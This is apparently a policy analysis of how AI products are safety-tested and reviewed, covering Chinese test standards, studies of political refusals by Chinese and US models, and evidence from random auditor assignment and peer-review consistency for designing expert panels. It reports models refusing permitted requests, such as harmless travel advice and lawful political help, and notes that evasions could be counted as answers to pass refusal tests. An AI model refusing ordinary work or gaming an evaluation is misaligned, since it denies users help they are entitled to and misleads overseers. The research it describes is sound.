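The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers, so users of the finished service should see fewer failures than the mark allows.

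### What a pass means

If 90% of 1,000 answers must be acceptable, up to 100 can fail. The chance of passing one such check depends on the model's true rate, *p*, the share of acceptable answers it would give over a very large number of similar questions:

P(pass) = P(X ≥ 900), where X ~ Binomial(1,000, *p*)

| True rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
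| 92% | 99% |

So 1,000 questions are enough to distinguish a model at 88% from one at 92%. But a model just below the mark can pass by chance, and the standard doesn't limit repeat attempts. With 20 fresh samples, the 88% model has about a 42% chance of passing at least once, which is another reason for reviewers to see every run.

A bigger problem is that the pass mark applies to the overall score, with no minimum for each risk. A model that failed every question about promoting terrorism but answered everything else well would probably pass both tests. If the first question bank has 2,000 questions and 50 are about terrorism, the model would score about 97.5%. If the second has 500 questions and 20 are about terrorism, it would refuse about 96% of the questions it should refuse.

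If none of 1,000 test answers fails, the model's true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). That rate hardly matters for mildly rude answers, but an image generator that received a million requests for sexual images of children could produce up to 3,000 of them. A panel should set a separate, far stricter limit for harms like this and treat any failure as a reason to withhold approval.

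The public rarely sees the results of safety tests in China. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, but outsiders can't see how those models scored.

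### Changes since 2024

The standard replaced much of the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The pass marks are the same, but under the 2024 document, keyword checks and classifier checks of the answers were separate tests that each required 90%.

The 2024 document also directed developers to steer conversations towards "positive" content, banned training on information that China blocks, and required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that had completed filing. It called on developers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The 2025 standard omits these provisions but adds a requirement for test questions in every language the service supports.

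The new standard moves the list of risks and the test methods into appendices "for reference". The 90% mark remains in the main text, but the refusal marks appear only in an appendix, which makes them look more like guidance. Officials who handle filings may still expect companies to meet them.

### Whose values?

The Communist Party's twelve core socialist values include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality. The test checks for eight types of forbidden content, and several of these bans protect the state. It doesn't measure how well a model promotes the twelve values.

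Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human-rights treaty from 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government can restrict that freedom only by law and only where necessary, for instance to protect national security or other people's reputations. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty binds governments rather than companies, so it is more useful for judging a government's content rules than for grading a chatbot's answers.

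Some companies publish their own rules for their models, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These rules cover many things that governments and treaties don't address, such as how a model should handle a user's mistaken belief. Each company can change its rules at any time.

All three approaches can support a ban on sexual images of children, so a panel can enforce that ban without choosing between political systems. The approaches differ when a child asks the homework chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. An accurate answer includes the army's killing of protesters, which a Chinese official might consider harmful to the national image. Under Article 19, the government would have to justify suppressing that answer.

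Reviewers should separate facts from value judgements in such a case. The killings are politically sensitive but not in doubt, so an accuracy test should mark a model wrong if it denies them. Whether the model should also call the government illegitimate is a question of values, on which a panel has no special expertise.

### What experiments have found

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other five refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

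Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, the sort of overcaution the standard's third test is meant to prevent.

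The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't fully explain the larger gap on more sensitive ones. But models from different countries also differ in their data and design, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, partly addressed this problem by comparing each model's responses to different versions of the same request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four US models refused in English.

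| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to criticise the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 41.7% of requests that only expressed opposition to it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors focused on posts that could mobilise people.

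The same study shows why simple comparisons between countries can mislead. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models seemed more reluctant than the US models about politics in particular, by 18.4 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the US models.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. The Chinese models sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese without refusing, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't define a refusal, so a developer could count these evasions as answers and pass the third test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Reviewers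 who test in only one language could therefore miss most of these evasions and talking points.

Western models have related problems, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). For a study in Nature, researchers asked Western models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Chinese state media in the training data is the likely cause. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers became friendlier to Beijing nearly 80% of the time.

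Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from the US and China with requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests when the target was in a country that restricts speech and 14% when it was in a freer one. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this pattern.

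A low score can also reflect general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the models complied almost as often as they did on other political content. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the critical claims (83%) than on benign ones (70%), so its caution wasn't specific to China.

The choice of questions can also change how models rank. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia articles on social issues, and in English DeepSeek refused 2.5% of it, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. A panel that tested only such material would conclude that DeepSeek was the more open model.

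### The dispute over state review

The main objection to official tests of content is that they are censorship. A government that can block a launch over a model's answers controls what millions of people can read, before anyone has asked the model a question. This control is also hard to see from outside. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a model's refusal.

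Such rules can also suppress more than the government intended. A developer risks punishment for a forbidden answer and usually loses little by refusing a harmless question, so it has reason to refuse too much. The Chinese models' behaviour is consistent with this, as they often refused to help with simple criticism, although three of the four correctly classified 95.2% of it as involving no mobilisation. The least restrictive Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. The rules may account for this difference, but so may ChatGLM's academic origins.

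Defenders of public review reply that developers already choose values for their users without asking them. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between regions, and even US models differed from one another on progressive values. According to the Nature study, a state can also influence a model through the text it publishes, so doing nothing isn't neutral.

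The reply shows that somebody has to choose, but not that the government should. A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another, but a national content rule applies to every legal service in the country. That difference matters less where two or three companies dominate the market.

A middle position is to have developers publish their rules and reviewers check whether the models follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. Software wrote prompts to test each statement, and the developer's own model judged the answers. The researchers found gaps in consistency of up to 20%, although this should be an easy test to pass. In one case, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees despite a rule that it should be "rationally optimistic".

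A panel can find fault without imposing its politics by testing a model against its developer's own promises. A developer that promises to treat political figures even-handedly breaks that promise if its model writes flyers against Trump but not Xi, whatever the reviewers think of either man. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% for even-handedness on the company's own evaluation, but a panel should choose its own cases, since the Oversight Board's flyer test found a large difference in an earlier Claude model's responses.

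The approach fails when the developer's rules are bad. A developer could promise very little, or openly promise to favour the ruling party, and still pass. The law would still need a short list of prohibitions that apply to everyone, such as the ban on sexual images of children. For everything else, the panel could require rules specific enough to test, publish the cases in which the model broke them, and let users decide whether they like the rules.

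## Does assigning reviewers at random make them more independent?

A reviewer has a reason to please the developer that chooses and pays it. If a company can pick from ten firms to review its homework chatbot, a firm that often recommends against launch will get less work, even if nobody asks it to lie. Assigning reviewers at random takes this choice away from the company, so a reputation for leniency no longer attracts clients.

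Random assignment can leave other incentives in place. If the fee is too low to pay for proper tests, the reviewer will probably skip some. If nobody checks the work, a careless or bribed reviewer risks little. If the company decides whether the reviewer gets a second term, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient during the first.

The best evidence on draws comes from pollution audits in India and municipal accounts in Italy.

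### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

This system had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

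Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
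- Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, where auditors weren't expecting it. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported that about 85% were. So these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

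The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

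About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits didn't rise significantly. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

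We can't tell from this experiment how much random assignment contributed, because all parts of the new system were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient despite the re-checks. The researchers also argue that random assignment isn't enough unless the fee covers the cost of the work.

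Some evidence suggests that pay had a separate effect. Pollution readings in the new system's audits rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing of the bonus. A legislator who copies only the random assignment can't assume it will cut false reports by 80%, or by any particular amount.

### Italy's municipal auditors

Italian municipalities need an auditor to approve their accounts and advise them on their budgets. The mayor's majority on the council used to be able to choose the auditor. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced that choice with a random draw.

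Local offices of the interior ministry now draw names by computer from a list of qualified accountants who have volunteered. They draw three names for each post, and the municipality must appoint the first of the three who is eligible and willing. About 20% of those drawn first decline, especially if they live far away.

Italy comes closer than Gujarat to isolating the draw, because the other conditions changed less.

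| Incentive | Gujarat experiment | Italian reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By lot instead of by the plant | By lot instead of by the council |
| Payment | Higher flat fee from a central fund | Same national limits on fees as before |
| Checks on the auditor's work | New surprise re-checks | No new checks |
| Reappointment | The plant no longer decides | The council no longer decides |

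Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. The timing depended on when that auditor had been appointed, not on the municipality's finances. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could therefore compare municipalities that had just switched with others that had not yet switched.

The draw broke most of the visible ties between auditors and the people they audited.

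| Share of auditors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| lived in the municipality they audited | 31% | Less than 1% |
| got a second term there | 57% | 1% |
| shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Municipalities with a randomly assigned auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt, and their net surplus rose by 8%. They didn't cut spending, but their revenue from the local property tax rose by over 20%, apparently because they collected tax on more of the property that owners had hidden.

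The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been a local resident, and also where that auditor had been in a first term and so could hope for a second. The gains came mainly from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

The reform also brought almost 14,000 new auditors onto the list, about 60% of the total. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came from these newcomers. Larger municipalities had to take auditors with experience of municipal work and also improved, so the newcomers can't explain the whole effect.

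In a newer version of the study, Vannutelli adds that the effects increase with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between independence and knowledge. An AI panel could face the same trade-off, because reviewers who have never worked with an AI company may be harder to influence but may also be more likely to be misled.

*Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from Trinity College Dublin, reached more mixed conclusions about the same reform. It used Benford's law to look for manipulated accounts. According to this law, in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented figures often don't fit this pattern. Across Italy, the draw had no effect on how well municipal accounts fitted the pattern. In the Centre-South, where councils had reappointed 65% of auditors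 compared with 46% in the North, the accounts moved closer to it.

Barone and colleagues also found that reported surpluses fell by 34–42 euros per resident, the opposite of Vannutelli's result. They think independent auditors stopped municipalities from hiding bad finances. This is plausible, because honest reporting can make things look worse. In Gujarat, audits under the new system showed more pollution even though the plants were polluting less. If a government starts choosing AI reviewers at random and they report more problems, the products haven't necessarily become worse.

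But the fall in surpluses depends heavily on a comparison with regions that did not adopt the draw during the study. Vannutelli excludes those regions because they set their own fiscal rules. When Barone and colleagues compared only municipalities that switched at different times, the estimates ranged from a fall of 12 euros to a rise of 13. Among municipalities with over 15,000 residents, reported surpluses rose. Vannutelli also defines a surplus differently, leaving out money from central government and interest on debt. Vannutelli's comparison is more convincing on surpluses, but the Dublin paper is a good reason not to expect the same benefit everywhere.

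More recent work supports the idea that randomly assigned auditors report more honestly. Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues (2026) found in *The value of information for regulatory enforcement* that these auditors report more financial irregularities, especially in municipalities at high risk of default and in those where local ties had been stronger. Judges at the national audit court then took more enforcement action, with the largest increase in the high-risk municipalities.

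Political bargaining has also weakened the draw. In December 2019, large municipalities negotiating with the national government won back the right to choose the head of their audit board. AI companies would have similar reasons to lobby for a say in who chairs a panel.

### The arithmetic of capture

A random draw can also produce a bad panel. Suppose the Hangzhou company from the earlier example needs a panel's approval for its companion chatbot. The province has a pool of 60 experts, 12 of whom are captured, meaning they will vote for the company whatever the evidence. Under China's two-thirds rule, the project needs the votes of four of the panel's five members.

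If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*, the chance that a random panel has at least four captured members is:

P = [C(12, 4) × C(48, 1) + C(12, 5)] ÷ C(60, 5) = 24,552 ÷ 5,461,512 ≈ 0.45%

If an official who favours the company can choose the panel, four captured experts in the whole province are enough to guarantee approval. If the panel is drawn at random, even 12 captured experts will secure approval in fewer than 1 in 200 cases.

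The protection weakens quickly as the pool gets worse.

| Captured experts in the pool | Four or more on the panel | Three or more | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 0.45% | 5% | 26% |
| 24 of 60 | 7.8% | 31% | 67% |
| 36 of 60 | 33% | 69% | 92% |

With 36 captured experts in the pool, the company can count on four votes in a third of draws. Random assignment prevents anyone from handpicking the panel, but it doesn't protect against a captured pool. Who selects the pool therefore matters as much as who runs the draw. If the AI industry employs or funds most of the qualified people, it could capture the pool without bribing anyone.

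The voting rule also makes a large difference. If three votes were enough to approve the project, 12 captured experts in the pool would have the votes to approve it on 5% of panels instead of 0.45%. But a two-thirds rule makes it easier to block a good product. If 12 experts in the pool were loyal to a competitor, 26% of panels would include at least two of them, enough to prevent approval.

These figures hold only if everyone in the pool is equally likely to serve. In practice some experts will decline, as they do in Italy, and a low fee may drive away the independent ones first. If half of the 48 independent experts decline while all 12 captured ones stay in the pool, the chance of four captured members rises from 0.45% to 3.4%.

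A company could also undermine random assignment by withdrawing its application to get a new panel. If panels decide by simple majority, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one friendly majority in ten attempts. A resubmitted project should therefore go back to the same panel, unless a member has to be replaced for a good reason.

Random assignment also does little for independence when panels must include people with rare expertise. If every panel needs a child psychologist and the pool contains only two, the company can guess fairly well who will review its system and build a relationship with them beforehand. Creating a national pool of reviewers would help more than improving the way they are randomly selected.

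### Where reviewers are already drawn by lot

No AI law seems to require a random draw of expert reviewers. It is unclear whether any Chinese province has added one to the national measures. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that needs an outside certifier can generally choose which one, and pays for the service. This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although European certifiers may face better supervision.

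Other fields do use random assignment. In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors, and it introduced these changes in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the experiment. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions, including citizen activism and agreement among industry, auditors and the regulator that the old system was failing. Software now makes the assignments so that neither auditors nor officials can choose, according to J-PAL.

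India has since included random selection of auditors in its national rules on environmental audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique written by two law students, points out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when they conflict. The officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. So an official who can't choose the auditor can still override the auditor's findings, and the public may never find out. As of 30 December 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency to register auditors, so the rules have no track record yet.

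Chinese officials already use expert pools in public procurement. Under the finance ministry's 2016 measures, government buyers normally select bid evaluators by random draw from official pools. But if a project is so complex that a draw is unlikely to find suitable experts, the buyer can choose them with its supervising department's consent. If the same exception applied to ethics reviews, it could cover most of the AI projects that need a panel.

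Small changes to a draw can give the choice back to the party under review. Friuli Venezia Giulia, an autonomous Italian region, draws three candidates for each auditor's post and lets the municipality choose among them. If a fifth of a 60-person pool is captured, drawing one name gives a 20% chance of a captured auditor, while drawing three gives about a 50% chance that the municipality can choose one. In Sicily, the city council conducts the draw, which Vannutelli thinks increases the risk of illegal interference.

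Software doesn't rule out cheating either. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security at an association of US state lotteries, secretly added code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates, and pleaded guilty in 2017. There seem to be no reliable figures on how often people rig draws of experts, which have a less visible prize than lotteries and fewer people watching.

The authority could guard against a rigged draw with little effort by giving an outside body a numbered list of the pool beforehand and taking the random numbers from a public source that nobody involved controls. The outside body could then repeat the calculation and expose a false result, but this wouldn't stop the company from approaching panel members afterwards. To prevent such contact, China's bidding law keeps evaluators' names secret until the buyer has picked a winner. Secrecy would be harder for an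 ethics panel that needs to question the developer.

### From pollution readings to ethical judgement

The evidence from auditors applies best to the factual parts of an AI review. If a reviewer reports that the homework chatbot referred distressed children to a trusted adult in 98% of tests, a second team can repeat a random 20% of those tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Assigning reviewers at random and paying them a fixed fee would give them less reason to exaggerate, and the repeated tests could show whether they had.

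A judgement that the chatbot's benefits justify its risks, by contrast, can't be checked against a true reading, so a second panel's disagreement doesn't show that the original panel was biased or careless. Paying reviewers for accuracy could even do harm, because they would be rewarded for agreeing with whoever re-checks their work, which would encourage everyone to give the conventional answer.

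Reviewers who are independent of the developer can still be biased or show poor judgement. A random draw reproduces, on average, the outlook common in the pool. If most AI experts underestimate how attached lonely people become to chatbots, even a fair draw will repeatedly produce panels that underestimate it too. This is one argument for including ordinary citizens.

Academic promotions in Spain offer a closer parallel, since they depend on expert opinion rather than measurement. In the 2000s, Spain drew the members of its national promotion committees by lot. In a 2015 study, Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues found that having a co-author or doctoral adviser drawn for the committee improved a candidate's prospects about as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in research output. Candidates promoted with such a connection also had weaker research records in later years, so the evaluators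 probably weren't just using inside knowledge of the candidates' talent.

The draw stopped candidates from arranging to have a friend on the committee, but some got one by chance. AI research is also a small field, and many experts have shared employers, funders or publications with the developers they would review. China's measures require panel members to declare direct interests, which might not include a former co-author. A law that uses a draw should define these connections more broadly and exclude connected experts before the draw, even though this shrinks the pool.

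## How well do expert panels judge, and how should they be composed?

A panel that is independent of the developer can still miss a serious defect, or refuse a product that an equally qualified panel would have approved. The most direct way to measure this inconsistency is to have two panels review the same case separately. There seem to be no published comparisons of this kind for AI launches, but researchers have made them for conference papers, grant applications and medical studies.

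### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, picked about 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the second.

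| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

When the 2021 organisers asked the people who ran the committees about papers on which the two committees disagreed, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. But in 24 cases two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

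An ethics panel may have an easier job than a conference, because it only has to stop the bad products, while a conference has to pick the best quarter or so of its papers. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poor applications 81–82% of the time, but agreed on the top ones only 33–35% of the time.

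The result closest to an ethics panel's work is less encouraging. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Among the papers judged twice, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't random, but they depended mostly on who read the paper.

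A newer simulation suggests that cutting back on reviewing makes decisions less consistent. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to the public ratings of another large AI conference. They estimate that a new set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers accepted for 2027, down from 56% for 2023. They attribute most of the latest year's decline to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

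### Talking it over

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The reviewers didn't agree on the quality of the applications, or on how many weaknesses should lead to a given score. All the applications had eventually received funding, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers might have agreed more if some of the proposals had been very weak.

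Discussion made the members of a panel agree with each other but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report on four mock panels from the same project, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Each panel had apparently settled on its own idea of what a score meant. A panel reviewing AI should therefore record each member's judgement before it meets, or nobody will know whether its consensus came from the evidence or from its most persuasive member.

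The largest recent study is *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Differences between applications explained only 18–29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. A funder would have to average the scores of 8 to 14 reviewers to raise that share to 75%, a common standard for good reliability. Replacing unusual reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, since reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

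Agreement isn't always this low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research programme, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it.

### Ethics committees with the same file

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 British research ethics committees, whose members didn't know they were being compared. The proposed trial would test whether premature babies should keep receiving milk during blood transfusions. Practice already varied between hospitals. Babies would take part unless their parents objected.

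Nine committees approved the trial, and the other three rejected it because they considered this form of consent invalid. A researcher who applied to two of the 12 at random would have had a 41% chance of getting opposite answers.

England's health research regulator circulates real applications among its committees to compare their decisions. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two of these exercises. In the first, nine committees gave provisional approval to a trial of Chinese herbal medicine and six refused it. They raised 130 different issues, but more than half the committees raised the same issue in only eight cases. In the second, 15 committees gave provisional approval to a trial of sleeping boxes for babies and five refused it. The committees couldn't question the researchers in either exercise, so some of their doubts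 were probably avoidable.

These were awkward cases, so the figures don't measure how often committees disagree about routine ones. But developers of new AI products will submit many awkward cases.

### Three votes or four?

Some inconsistency comes from the voting rule. Suppose a panel has five independent reviewers, each of whom approves a sound application with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. If approval takes *m* votes, the chance of passing is:

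P(pass) = Σ C(5, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to 5

Here *p* is 0.8 or 0.3.

| Votes needed | Sound applications approved | Unsound applications approved | Chance that two panels disagree on a sound application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% | 11% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% | 39% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 44% |

Under China's rule of four votes in five, two such panels would disagree about a sound product 39% of the time, even with equally competent and honest reviewers.

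The better rule depends on how much harm a bad product could do. If 80 of 100 applications are sound, requiring a fourth vote blocks about 16 more good products and stops between two and three more bad ones. Blocking that many good products isn't justified if the worst a bad one could do is suggest a few bad recipes, but it is clearly justified if a bad one could encourage children to harm themselves.

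### Shared blind spots

These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. In practice, people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

Suppose a quarter of the unsound applications have a defect that nobody on the panel knows to look for, such as a filter that misses teenagers' slang for self-harm. Each reviewer treats these applications as sound and approves them with probability 0.8. If reviewers approve the other unsound applications with probability 0.13, their average approval rate for unsound applications is still about 0.3, so each reviewer looks as competent as before. But under the four-vote rule, the panel now approves 19% of unsound applications instead of 3%.

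A bigger panel makes this worse. With 15 independent reviewers and a two-thirds rule, 0.4% of unsound applications would pass. With the blind spot, 23% would pass, because a large panel is more likely to reach the majority's mistaken view.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels that average their scores instead of voting. If the reviewers' biases have a correlation of ρ, then *k* reviewers reduce bias only as well as this number of independent ones:

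*k*(effective) = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Twelve reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide as much information as 1.1 independent reviewers. Averaging their scores cancels out random errors and makes the result more precise, but the average is still almost as biased as one person's score.

High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. *APRES* (2026) found that AI reviewers were more consistent than human committees, especially when the models came from the same family. Models with similar training may make the same errors. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

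### Reserving seats

The best protection against a shared blind spot is a panel whose members know different things, but a simple random draw won't reliably produce one. Suppose a pool of 60 has 30 technical experts, 12 lawyers, nine ethicists and nine people with expertise on the affected group, such as child psychologists or youth workers. 43% of five-person panels drawn at random from this pool would have nobody with expertise on the affected group, and only 15% would include all four kinds of expertise.

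A stratified draw solves this by assigning each seat a field of expertise and drawing a name for it from the people in the pool who work in that field. For the homework chatbot, the panel might have two technical experts, a lawyer, an ethicist and a child psychologist.

Panel seats can be difficult to fill. French research ethics committees must each have at least six representatives of patients' or users' associations, four legal experts and two ethics experts, among others. *Postes vacants au sein des comités de protection des personnes (CPP) Ile-de-France* (2026), a list from the Paris region's health agency, shows 27 vacancies for patients' and users' representatives on ten committees, which should have at least 60 such representatives in total. A law that reserves a seat for an affected group should also provide for paying and training the person who fills it.

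A seat on the panel doesn't guarantee a specialist influence. If only the child psychologist on a five-member panel recognises a defect and votes no, while each of the other four members approves with probability 0.8, the product still has a 41% chance of getting four votes. If the psychologist's seat went to someone else with the same 0.8 probability of approving, the chance would be 74%. A useful rule would require the majority to answer a specialist's objection in writing before approving the product.

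### Experts who have worked for developers

In a small field, strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave too few eligible reviewers. Suppose 20 people in a country know a lot about emotional dependence on chatbots, and 15 of them have worked for an AI developer or accepted money from one. Excluding all 15 leaves five people, whom any company could identify and try to win over. If only four of the 15 have ties to the company under review or a direct competitor, excluding just those four leaves 16.

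*Menage a Quoi?* describes a Canadian health-research competition that randomly assigned three reviewers to each application after excluding anyone with a conflict. An AI authority could do the same, with different consequences for different connections:

| Connection | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Job, shares or funding from the developer or a direct competitor in the past five years | Exclusion before the draw |
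| Recent joint research with the project's leaders, or a close personal relationship | Exclusion before the draw |
| Past work for another AI company | Public disclosure, and at most two such members on a panel of five |
| Published views on AI in general | Disclosure only |
| A public statement that this product should or shouldn't launch | Exclusion from this case |

Five years is a judgement call, but there must be some limit on how long past ties exclude an expert, because former employees often understand best how a company tests its products. An excluded expert can still answer the panel's questions but not vote.

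Exclusion rules also let developers remove critics, since a small research grant could disqualify a critic for five years. Experts should therefore agree to take no money from developers while they are in the pool, and the authority should pay them enough to make that reasonable.

### Fresh panels or a standing board?

A fresh panel forms for one case and then dissolves. A standing board keeps the same members for years.

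| | Fresh panel | Standing board |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Members may never see a second case | Members learn which promises developers keep |
| Precedent | Similar products may get different answers | Members remember earlier decisions |
| Speed | The authority must find and brief people each time | Members know the procedure and meet regularly |
| Lobbying | The developer doesn't know whom to approach until the draw | The developer has years to build relationships |

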